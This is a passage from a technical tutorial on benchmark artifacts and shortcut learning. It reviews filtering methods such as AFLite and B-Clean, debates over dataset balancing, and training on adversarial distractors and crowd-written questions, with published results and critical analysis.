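3. Give each example a *predictability score*, which is the share of its predictions that were correct. Only predictions by classifiers that hadn't trained on the example count.
4. Delete the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 0.75.
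5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on what is left, and stop when fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75.

An example that the classifiers label correctly in 45 of 50 predictions has a score of 0.9 and is likely to be deleted. Repeating the filtering matters because each deletion changes which of the remaining examples are predictable. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of examples in one pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining examples, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

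Filtering reduced SNLI's training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. The table compares accuracy, in percent, on the full dataset, with a random training subset of the same size, and on the filtered dataset:

| | Full | Random subset | Filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa lost only 4.3 points when trained on the random subset, so the smaller training set explains little of its 30-point drop. But AFLite deletes examples that classifiers built on RoBERTa predict easily, so a drop was bound to happen and doesn't show that those examples contained artifacts. The classifiers use the full input, so AFLite can also delete an example that is easy because the inference is simple. For example, it deleted a fair test in which the premise describes a man in a green apron smiling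 behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles."

Better evidence comes from tests that other researchers built separately. In this experiment, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 182,000 filtered examples and compared it with RoBERTa trained on all 550,000. On the three parts of HANS, which tests whether a model relies on word overlap between the two sentences, the filtered version scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5%, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% for the full version. On most of the other tests the two scored about the same, even though the filtered version had trained on only a third of the data.

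The HANS gains may come partly from the filtered dataset's mix of labels. The researchers scored only the cases in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis, and the filtered dataset has many more neutral examples. A model that learns to answer "neutral" more often would do better on those cases even if it were no better at comparing the sentences.

### What a filtered test set measures

People also scored 10 points lower on the filtered SNLI, so some of the remaining examples are hard or unclear for people too. For example, AFLite kept the pair "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and "A man giving a speech", which is labeled neutral, although many people would choose entailment.

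In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted AFLite to filter only the test questions of two inference datasets and two multiple-choice question-answering datasets. They repeated the filtering with each of 18 language models and then tested all 18 on every filtered set.

Test sets filtered by stronger models were harder for nearly every model. After the strongest model had filtered MultiNLI, no model scored above 45%, although most had scored between 80% and 90% before. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. No model ranked higher on the test set it had filtered itself, and all except the weakest, which were already at the bottom, dropped several places.

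Five people had labeled each example in the two inference datasets, and filtering with stronger models left examples on which those people agreed less. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. Some of the changes in rank are expected, because a few questions can change the order of the models when they all score between 35% and 45%. A filtered test set is therefore a poor basis for ranking models unless it was filtered with several different models and people have checked the remaining examples.

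### Iterative Bias Pruning and VSI-Bench-Debiased

Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite's loop to target only questions that can be answered without the image. Their *Iterative Bias Pruning* ranks questions by the bias score from the test-set audit, which comes from a model that isn't given the image. A question therefore shouldn't get a high score just because the object is in plain view.

The designer sets the total number of questions to remove, the number to remove at a time and a score threshold. The procedure scores the remaining questions and stops if none is above the threshold. Otherwise it removes the highest-scoring batch and scores the rest again. Without the new scores, a designer could fail to notice that removing too many questions with the answer "2" had made "3" the best guess.

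The best-documented case is VSI-Bench-Debiased, which Brown and colleagues made with handwritten filters rather than the automatic procedure. These use statistics of the correct answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions (54%).

The researchers then tested LLaVA-Video-7B after training it on the 10,000 questions from VSI-Bench's templates. Its scores were:

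| Test set | With video | Without video | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| 54% removed at random | not reported | not reported | 12.4 |

The lower blind score alone shows little, since the filters were designed to remove guessable questions. The gap is more informative, because a test that had only become harder could lower both scores equally. But removing half of a test set can also change the gap by chance. When the same number of questions was removed at random, the gap averaged 12.4 over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The filtered set's gap of 16.7 is far outside the usual range, so the result depends on which questions the filters removed.

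The same figures imply that the model scored about 64 on the removed questions with the video and 55 without it. Since the video added about 9 points, many of those questions partly tested understanding of the video. The remaining questions still allow shortcuts. Training on the template questions raised the model's score on the debiased set by 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it, so two thirds of the gain didn't depend on the video, down from 92% on the original set.

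Plain random removal has a weakness as a control because it roughly preserves the original mix of question types, while the filters changed it. The filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. If the video helps more with some question types than others, the new mix alone could widen the gap.

The automatic procedure helps to rule out the mix of question types as the main explanation. When Brown and colleagues used it to remove 54% of every question type, which leaves the mix unchanged, the gap rose to 14.1. When it removed as many questions of each type as the handwritten filters had, the gap was 14.5 or 14.7, depending on the random seed. The mix therefore seems to matter little, and most of the remaining difference from 16.7 probably comes from which questions the handwritten filters removed within each type. One version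 of the automatic procedure, which grouped questions only by answer format and removed 19.5% of them, failed to raise the gap from 12.4.

The changed mix is a practical problem even if it doesn't explain the wider gap. Easy questions make up 56% of the relative-direction questions in the debiased version, up from 22% in VSI-Bench, so a model's score on this skill now mostly reflects the easy cases. Only 54 medium-difficulty questions remain, so a score on them has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Brown and colleagues therefore present the debiased version as a separate test, not a replacement.

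Filtering also changes the gap less for models that hadn't exploited the shortcuts. The gap widened from 19.2 to 26.0 points for Cambrian-S, a video model for spatial reasoning that had the highest blind score on the original dataset. For the five models with the lowest blind scores, the gap changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. Brown and colleagues didn't repeat their audit on the debiased set, so it may contain new patterns. For example, filtering HellaSwag into GoldenSwag made the answer options more revealing to fine-tuned models.

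### B-Clean: removing whatever current models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a simpler filter, B-Clean, for comparing a chosen set of models. Each model answers the whole benchmark without images, and the tester deletes every question that any model answered correctly. The tester can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and delete any others it answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images.

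The researchers applied B-Clean, without the optional step, to three benchmarks using GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. The last three columns show accuracy with images before and after cleaning, in percent:

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
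| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

B-Clean removes about three quarters of each benchmark, but it would remove about half even if no question could be answered without its image. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on $1 - (3/4)^3 = 58\%$ of questions with four options and 49% of questions with five, and B-Clean would delete those questions.

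The image made a difference for many of the deleted questions. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro answered about 717 questions correctly with the images, and only 56 of those survived the cleaning. It had answered 335 correctly without the images, so it got at least 326 of the deleted questions right with the image but wrong without it. The cleaning removed these because one of the other two models had answered them correctly without the image.

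The remaining questions are also unusual because three strong models all answered them incorrectly from the text alone. In some cases the text probably points toward a wrong answer. A model that can't make out the image will tend to repeat its text-only guess, and B-Clean keeps only questions where that guess was wrong. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. But with only 240 questions, all three scores are consistent with random guessing.

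Mislabeled questions also tend to survive filtering, since a good model rarely picks the wrong answer that the benchmark marks as correct. If 4% of a benchmark's questions are mislabeled and filtering removes three quarters of the benchmark but none of those questions, they make up 16% of what remains.

Asadi and colleagues take the changed order of the models on two of the three benchmarks as a sign that blind guessing had inflated the original rankings. In both cases, the only change was that GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places. After cleaning, they are 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro (about five questions) and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM (about ten questions), so chance could easily explain either swap.

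The researchers say that B-Clean scores are relative, and that testers shouldn't compare them with the scores of models that took no part in the cleaning. A new model would have an advantage, because the questions it happens to guess right are still in the set. Claude Haiku's filtering of the Ukrainian law exam similarly left a set that was hard for Haiku but not for GPT-5.6. B-Clean therefore leaves a benchmark that is hard for the models used in the cleaning, and it isn't clearly fair even to them. Testing each model several times with the options in different orders, and deleting only the questions it answers correctly every time, would keep many of the questions that B-Clean deletes because of lucky guesses.

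### How balanced should a dataset be?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task that requires a full understanding of language, no single feature, such as one word, should reveal anything about the answer by itself. The word "amazing" shouldn't predict that a review is positive, because the reviewer might have written "not amazing" or meant it sarcastically. They therefore treat every correlation between a single feature and the answer as an artifact.

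To find such correlations, they use a standard statistical test. If a feature occurs in $n$ examples, a share $\hat{p}$ of those examples has a given answer, and the share expected without an artifact is $p_0$, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Suppose the word "clock" occurs in 400 yes/no questions, and the answer to 60% of them is "yes" instead of the expected 50%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/400} = 0.025$, so $z = 0.10/0.025 = 4$. Chance would produce a deviation this large in either direction about once in 16,000 tries. An auditor who tests 10,000 words needs a stricter threshold of about 4.6 to keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, and "clock" would fall slightly short of it.

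A high $z$ means that a correlation probably isn't due to chance, but the correlation may still be small. A word that occurs in 40,000 questions also gets a $z$ of 4 if the answer is "yes" 51% of the time, and a model that exploits it gains only one percentage point of accuracy on those questions. In a large enough dataset, nearly every common word will fail the test, so an auditor should also look at $\hat{p} - p_0$ before deciding what to repair.

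Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing can't solve the problem of shortcuts. After a builder balances individual words, models can still use combinations of words, such as the paired code words that Feng and colleagues added to SNLI. Balancing ever larger combinations eventually removes everything a model could learn from. They also argue that a fully balanced dataset would discard common sense and world knowledge. A model trained on equal numbers of yellow and blue bananas would be worse at naming a banana's color in a dim photograph. They suggest giving models richer context, letting them decline to answer, and relying less on training with large datasets.

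Their first argument is convincing against trying to remove every artifact from a dataset, but removing the largest ones can still help a lot. Their second argument is stronger for training data than for tests. A model in use should know that bananas are usually yellow, but a test of vision needs some bananas that aren't. The second argument also applies only to regularities that hold outside the dataset. The rule that excludes single objects from VSI-Bench's counting questions doesn't reflect anything about actual rooms, so correcting it would not remove any useful knowledge.

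### Choosing a repair

Rewriting is the best choice when the builder controls the source of the pattern. In VSI-Bench, the builder could include objects that occur once and choose objects that vary more in size. The longest side of its dishwashers averages 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. For ceiling lights, the average is 71.8 cm and the standard deviation is 55.8 cm, so guessing a typical length is much less useful.

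Rebalancing suits a dataset with a known skew and a supply of new material. Adding a second photograph that changes the answer keeps the original question, but it requires finding the photograph and paying people to answer the question again. Discarding some questions with common answers is cheaper if a program can generate replacements.

Removing questions is often the only option for a finished test set. The builder should compare the pruned set with one made by removing questions at random, preferably within each question type. People should also read a sample of the deleted and kept questions, and the builder should then repeat the audit. Publishing both the full and pruned sets lets others check whether a model's rank depends on the pruning.

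Keeping the questions and reporting the blind score makes sense when the questions test something worthwhile and models guess the answers from general knowledge, as on MMMU. This approach doesn't favor any particular model. Testers need to measure both the blind and sighted scores for each new model, because a question that one model can't guess may be easy for the next to guess.

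## Training on automatically generated adversarial examples

A dataset builder can also keep every question and add altered copies on which the shortcut fails. If a program makes the copies, they take little effort to produce, and nobody has to label them because the correct answer stays the same. Jia and Liang tried this with the misleading sentences they had used to test SQuAD models, and their first attempt created new artifacts.

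They couldn't afford to have crowdworkers correct a sentence for every training question. They therefore ran only the automatic steps of AddSent, which turn a question into a similar-looking statement with a false answer, and put the result, sometimes ungrammatical, at the end of the passage. They trained the reading model BiDAF twice from scratch, once on the original data and once on the original data plus the altered copies. Its F1 scores were:

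| Test | Original data | With altered copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Despite the good results in the first two rows, the extra training gained only 4.9 points on AddSentMod, a variant of AddSent that Jia and Liang made as a check. AddSentMod puts the misleading sentence at the beginning of the passage and uses different false answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" when the question asks for a person. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual false answers.

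In the altered copies, the last sentence never contained the correct answer, and AddSent used only one false answer for each type of question. A model could use both patterns to reject the added sentence without checking whether it answered the question.

The rule the model learned was probably narrower than "ignore the last sentence". SQuAD passages often have only three to seven sentences, so the last one must contain many of the correct answers. A model that never took an answer from there would have lost far more than 0.7 points on ordinary questions. The trained model may have ignored the last sentence only when an earlier sentence also matched the question. Such a rule would barely lower the score on ordinary questions, so it can't be detected from that score.

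### Random positions and varied false answers

Wang and Bansal (2018) removed both regularities in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. Their version, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor sentence at a random position. It draws the false answer at random from all answers of the same type in SQuAD's training set, so the false alternative to "Prague" could be any of many places.

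Placing the distractor at random prevents a model from using position to distinguish it from the sentence containing the answer. Suppose a passage has five sentences and the answer is equally likely to be in any of them. If the distractor always comes last, the sixth sentence never contains the answer. If the distractor's position is random, each of the six positions has a $1/6$ chance of holding the distractor and a $5/6 \times 1/5 = 1/6$ chance of holding the answer.

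Wang and Bansal tested this on an extended version of BiDAF that was among the best SQuAD models of early 2018. They trained it on the original data, on data with AddSent examples, and on data with AddSentDiverse examples. The adversarial examples made up 20% of the training data in the last two cases. The F1 scores were:

| Training data | Ordinary questions | Distractor at end (AddSent) | Distractor at front | Distractor at random position | Front, new false answers (AddSentMod) |
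| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

When a model was trained on AddSent examples, moving the distractor from the end of the passage to the front lowered its score by 27.6 points, and also changing the false answers lowered it by another 5.1. When the model was trained on AddSentDiverse examples instead, its four adversarial scores were within 1.5 points of each other.

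The model trained on the diverse data scored slightly lower on AddSent itself than the model trained on AddSent (76.95 compared with 79.55). This is expected, because a model trained on AddSent can use regularities that the diverse data doesn't have. A comparison on AddSent alone would therefore have favored the worse training set.

To examine position separately, Wang and Bansal trained the same model on data that differed only in where the distractor went:

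| Position in training | F1, distractor at end | F1, distractor at front |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Third | 75.47 | 72.79 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Sixth | 77.73 | 64.42 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

They had predicted the results for the third and sixth positions from how often each position held the distractor, counting from both ends of the passage. The sixth position is at or near the end of a typical SQuAD passage, so a model trained with the distractor there should do much better when the test distractor comes last, and it did. Training with the distractor in the middle works fairly well because its distance from the start varies with passage length, but the distractor is then rarely the first or last sentence.

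The choice of false answers mattered less. A model trained with AddSent's fixed false answers scored 77.37 with the distractor at the front and 73.65 when the false answers also changed. A model trained with varied false answers scored 77.45 and 77.06 on the same two tests. Training with a fixed list could also hurt performance on ordinary questions, since a model that has learned to reject "Chicago" may reject it when it is correct.

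All four adversarial tests use AddSent's grammar rules and word substitutions, so the model may have learned to recognize their stiff phrasing rather than to resist misleading sentences in general. Sentences that a person writes from scratch, or the word sequences that AddAny finds, would be a harder test of whether the training transfers.

### What the advertised gain measures

Wang and Bansal report a "36.5% increase in F1 score" on AddSent, but the rise from 42.45 to 78.91 is 36.5 F1 points, or 86% in relative terms. The model that scored 78.91 had two extra features for each word in the question and passage. These indicate whether the other text contains a synonym or an antonym of that word, according to the dictionary database WordNet.

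The features address a weakness in the model's word representations, which come from the contexts in which words occur. "Domestic" and "foreign" occur in similar contexts and so get similar representations, although AddSent uses such pairs to change a question's meaning. The F1 scores with and without the features were:

| Training data | Features | Ordinary questions | AddSent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
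| Original | No | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| Original | Yes | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| With AddSentDiverse | No | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| With AddSentDiverse | Yes | 84.49 | 78.91 |

The features added about 2 points on AddSent with either training set, which doesn't support Wang and Bansal's claim that they increase robustness only in combination with adversarial training. Adversarial training did change the features' effect on ordinary questions, where they recovered most of the lost point. Differences this small could also come from chance variation between training runs.

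The advertised figure is also weak evidence for AddSentDiverse, because training on plain AddSent reached 79.55 on the same test. The rise from 41.96 to 77.06 on AddSentMod is better evidence.

In an analysis of the final model's remaining errors on AddSent, 64% were on questions it also got wrong without the distractor. In another 33%, the model took its answer from the distractor. Some of those distractors were malformed and actually answered the question. If such sentences get into the training data, the model is penalized for a correct answer, so people should check a sample of the data before training.

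### Questions that need two documents

Adversarial training can also target a shortcut that skips part of the reasoning. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, each supposed to require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The model gets ten paragraphs (called documents here), two with those facts and eight irrelevant ones that an algorithm chose for their similarity to the question.

One question asks what the football organization IFFHS voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. One document names the father, Peter Schmeichel, and another says he was voted the World's Best Goalkeeper. But if only one document mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, a model can find the answer there without knowing who the father is. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 sampled questions that link two documents. According to them, the shortcuts exist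 because the dataset's question writers didn't see the eight irrelevant documents and so couldn't make sure that those documents contained a competing answer.

Jiang and Bansal's program supplies one. In their example, the question requires finding out that Sachin Warrier worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and then that the company's headquarters are in Mumbai. The program works as follows:

1. It copies the document about the company and replaces "Mumbai" with a similar word, "Delhi".
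2. It replaces the company's name with a randomly chosen article title, "Valencia Street Circuit". The copy no longer describes Warrier's employer, so Mumbai is still the only correct answer.
3. It adds the real article about the Valencia Street Circuit. Without this step, a model could recognize false documents because their titles occur nowhere else in the material.
4. It removes one of the original irrelevant documents for each document it adds.

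AddSent had no precaution like the third step. Jiang and Bansal found that models trained on data made without this step did equally well on test data made with it, so those models apparently hadn't used the titles as a clue. They kept the step because later models might do so. They also read 50 of the altered examples and found none in which a false document contradicted the correct answer.

They tested a standard model and a two-step model, which has a component that selects the relevant part of the question at each step and learns to find the linking name first. They trained each with and without an extra task, which was to mark the sentences that support the answer. The adversarial training set consisted of the ordinary data plus a random 40% of the altered examples. The table shows exact match in percent:

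| Model | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, adversarial test | Adversarial training, ordinary test | Adversarial training, adversarial test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Standard, marks evidence | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step, marks evidence | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

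All four models did much better on the adversarial test after adversarial training. The two that also learned to mark evidence nearly closed the gap between the ordinary and adversarial tests, and their ordinary scores rose slightly. The other two lost a little on ordinary questions and still had gaps of 4 to 5 points. Combining adversarial training with evidence marking probably works because a false document makes the shortcut fail, while the marked sentences show the model what to use instead.

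Moving the false documents to the front hardly changed the scores. Increasing their number from four to eight lowered the scores by 1.2 to 3.5 points. Both variants use the same kind of false document, so neither tests whether the models can handle a different kind of misleading text. A model may also have learned to detect mismatched names, such as a racing circuit's name given to an information technology company.

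Adding documents cannot fix a question that one document fully answers. For example, one HotpotQA question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director, and a single article names both the director and the producers. Jiang and Bansal advise question writers to make the last part of a multi-document question less specific. The phrase "what government position" fits many documents, but mentioning a vote by the IFFHS in 1992 nearly identifies the sentence with the answer.

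### Distracting text and current language models

Many systems now search a document collection and give the results to a language model along with the question. Search results often include passages that resemble the question but don't answer it, so researchers have begun training models on such passages.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, first measured how distracting each passage is. They gave a model one irrelevant passage and told it to give no answer if the passage didn't contain one. For question $q$ and passage $p$, the distracting effect is

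$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{no answer} \mid q, p).$$

A passage with a distracting effect of 0.9 leads the model to answer 90% of the time when it should decline. The researchers searched Wikipedia for distracting passages and had a language model write others. Some of the model-written passages described hypothetical situations or mentioned a wrong answer only to deny it.

They then fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, with five passages each. One training set used ordinary search results. Another used the most distracting passages, and half of its questions had no passage with the answer. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in percent, after training on each set:

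| Test questions | Answer in passages: ordinary set | Answer in passages: distracting set | Answer not in passages: ordinary set | Answer not in passages: distracting set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 62.4 | 59.8 | 21.0 | 32.0 |
| PopQA | 73.2 | 71.2 | 16.6 | 21.6 |
| TriviaQA | 87.1 | 87.0 | 56.8 | 68.9 |
| WebQA | 59.9 | 59.7 | 28.4 | 36.8 |

The entire gain came from questions whose passages didn't contain the answer, which the model had to answer from memory. Half of the distracting training set rewarded this. Answering from memory is useful in a search system but undesirable in a reading test, where a model shouldn't learn to ignore the passage. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy also rose on three of the four datasets when the passages contained the answer.

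The gains carried over to three datasets not used in training. But the researchers used the same methods to collect the test and training passages, so the result shows transfer to new questions rather than to new kinds of distraction.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared ways of training on distractors. Their 11 test datasets cover reading, reasoning, tool use and other tasks. To each question they added a random document, an unrelated conversation, or a misleading text that a language model had written for that question. The training data contained the same three kinds of distractor from other sources. The table shows average scores on questions with misleading texts:

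| Model | No extra training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, answer rewarded | Reinforcement learning, evidence also rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores of both Qwen models, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the loss of skills the models already had. In the last column, training also rewarded the model for quoting or paraphrasing the useful information, as judged by another model. As in HotpotQA, learning to identify the evidence made the training more effective.

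The averages are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest score, so the 6.3 in the table mostly reflects a score of 0.8 on one tool-use dataset. One of the paper's largest reported gains seems to be miscalculated. With random documents, the paper reports an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B after training with the evidence reward, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores listed is about 45. The untrained model's average was 35.7, so the gain was about 9 points, not 20.

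Harder distractors can also protect ordinary accuracy. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic word problems and added varying numbers of statements about irrelevant quantities. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 30,000 problems and measured how often every step of its solution was correct, in percent:

| Training problems | Tested with distractors | Tested without distractors |
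| --- | --- | --- |
| No distractors | 35.9 | 82.0 |
| Few | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Moderate number | 65.8 | 69.4 |
| Many | 78.0 | 82.3 |
| Mixture of the three levels | 73.2 | 78.1 |

Training with only a few distractors lowered scores on ordinary problems by almost 15 points, while training with many did not lower them. Yang and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters more than variety. That doesn't contradict Wang and Bansal's result, because the mixture varied the number of distractors, not their form or position. Yang and colleagues also report gains on out-of-distribution problems, but those problems had longer solutions, not a new kind of distractor.

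*Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) tests transfer more directly. It replaced some of the relevant documents with random ones during training. The trained models coped better with the same kind of noise, but not necessarily when they got 20 documents instead of five or when the system didn't reorder search results by relevance. The original 1-billion-parameter Llama model seemed to handle those changes better than any of the fine-tuned versions.

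Carefully chosen distractors may also help less as models improve. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) reports that training on random documents worked surprisingly well, and that more elaborate selection helped stronger models less. Amiraz and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Training on their distracting set instead of the best set of ordinary search results raised the smaller model's overall accuracy by 2.1 to 7.6 points, but changed the larger model's by between −0.8 and +2.6 points.

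### Working rules for adversarial training data

The main rule for building such data is to vary everything that shouldn't affect the answer. For text, this includes the position, length, wording and number of distractors, as well as the false answers. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training data with one to three decoy instructions and up to three irrelevant data blocks. The correct output stays the same, so a model that relies on the position of an instruction will make errors during training.

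For counting questions, a builder could train on pairs of images, such as an ordinary dog and one with five legs. If every edit adds one leg, a model can learn to add one to the usual number whenever an image looks edited. The builder should therefore also remove legs in some images, change the number by more than one in others, and make the ordinary images with the same tools. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* regenerates the ordinary images with the same image model used for the altered ones.

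Rules for keeping questions valid can create new shortcuts. *Back to the Question* (2026) describes training a vision-language model on multiple-choice questions with extra, irrelevant images. These come from the same source as the relevant image, so the model can't pick the right one by its general appearance. A geometry question, for example, gets other geometry images. If a question involves a person, however, the extra images must not show people. This rule prevents ambiguity, but it also lets the model find the right image by looking for any person.

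The test should use a different adversary from the training data. AddSentMod exposed AddSent's regularities with just two changes, but a test with new sentence forms would be stronger. *Seirênes* (2026) describes training a model against distractions generated during training. Its test distractions are produced with independently written prompts, and it also tests on math problems with a changed structure. For the dog images, a builder could train on images with added legs and test on images with missing legs, or train on animals and test on cars with an unusual number of wheels. The studies of distracting text don't show whether training on such image pairs would transfer.

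Accuracy on ordinary examples also needs checking, preferably in separate groups, because the average can hide a loss on passages whose last sentence contains the answer, or on questions where the model should use the passage instead of its memory. Yang and colleagues found that training can greatly improve adversarial scores while substantially lowering ordinary ones.

The right share of adversarial examples has to be found by experiment. Wang and Bansal used 20%, Jia and Liang about half, and Jiang and Bansal somewhat under 30%, but none compared different shares. The earlier formula for the average gradient toward the intended skill, $2p(1-p)$, roughly explains why a modest share can have a large effect. If the shortcut works on 95% of ordinary questions, $p$ is 0.95 and the gradient is 0.095. If 20% of the training data is examples on which the shortcut always fails, $p$ falls to $0.95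 \times 0.8 = 0.76$ and the gradient rises to 0.365.

A developer can train models with several shares of adversarial examples, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40%, while keeping the ordinary examples the same. The smallest share at which the score on the held-out adversary stops rising is a reasonable choice, provided that accuracy on ordinary examples hasn't fallen.

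## Training on questions people write to fool a model

A program that makes adversarial examples reuses the same few tricks, which a model can learn, but people can invent new ones. In *adversarial data collection*, crowdworkers write questions to fool a model, called the *adversary*, that answers them live. The researchers keep the questions it gets wrong.

### How the procedure works

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, used this method to collect 36,000 questions about SQuAD passages. It works as follows:

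1. A worker reads a passage, types a question and highlights the answer in the passage.
2. The adversary immediately gives its own answer.
3. A program computes the F1 score between the two answers. If it is above 40, the adversary wins and the worker tries again.
4. Otherwise, the program saves the question with the worker's answer.
5. Other people answer the saved question, to check that it is answerable.

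The F1 threshold of 40 gives the adversary credit for near misses. If the worker highlights "New York" and the adversary returns "New York City", F1 is 80 and the adversary wins. The rule can also wrongly count a question as having fooled the adversary. If the worker highlights one word and the adversary returns a five-word phrase containing it, precision is 1/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 33, which is below the threshold.

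The last step matters because faulty questions collect in such a dataset, as they do in a filtered one. A question with the wrong answer highlighted will nearly always count as fooling the adversary.

Bartolo and colleagues screened their workers, reviewed samples of their questions, and discarded all the work of anyone whose success rate fell below 80%. For the development and test sets, three other people answered each question, and the researchers kept it if at least one of them matched the original answer. Between 83% and 88% of questions passed, depending on the adversary. The researchers didn't check the 30,000 training questions this way, so roughly 12% to 17% of those may be faulty or very hard.

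Workers earned $2.00 for a task of up to five questions that beat the adversary. A task took about nine minutes against the weakest adversary and 11 to 12 against the other two, so average pay fell from about $13 an hour to about $10. Paying per task gives workers a reason to find one trick that works and repeat it, much as ordinary question writers fall into habits that save effort.

### Stronger adversaries make harder questions

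Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions against each of three adversaries, all trained on SQuAD:

| Adversary | Its F1 on SQuAD | How often writers beat it | Longest run of words shared by question and passage | People's F1 on the new questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 2.2 | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 2.1 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 2.0 | 73.7 |

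Questions written to fool a model have less of the word overlap with the passage that a word-matching shortcut relies on. Ordinary SQuAD questions share a run of three words with the passage on average, and the writers reduced this overlap. Instructions in the interface to avoid words from the passage probably contributed. The researchers also labeled 100 questions from each dataset by what a reader has to do to answer them. The passage states the answer nearly word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, compared with 8% of those written to fool BiDAF.

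Dates, names and numbers became rarer as answers, presumably because the adversary models were good at picking the only date in a passage. Questions that require outside knowledge or several facts became more common as the adversary models got stronger. But people's scores also fell, so some of the extra difficulty is unrelated to shortcuts.

### Training on the new questions

To see what a model learns from these questions, Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each set, or on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table shows F1 scores. The DROP and Natural Questions scores cover only questions in SQuAD's format.

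| Training questions | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

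Training on questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model than RoBERTa, gave a score of 39.9 on questions written to fool RoBERTa. Training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself gave a slightly higher score, 41.0. An old adversarial dataset can therefore still be useful for training a newer model.

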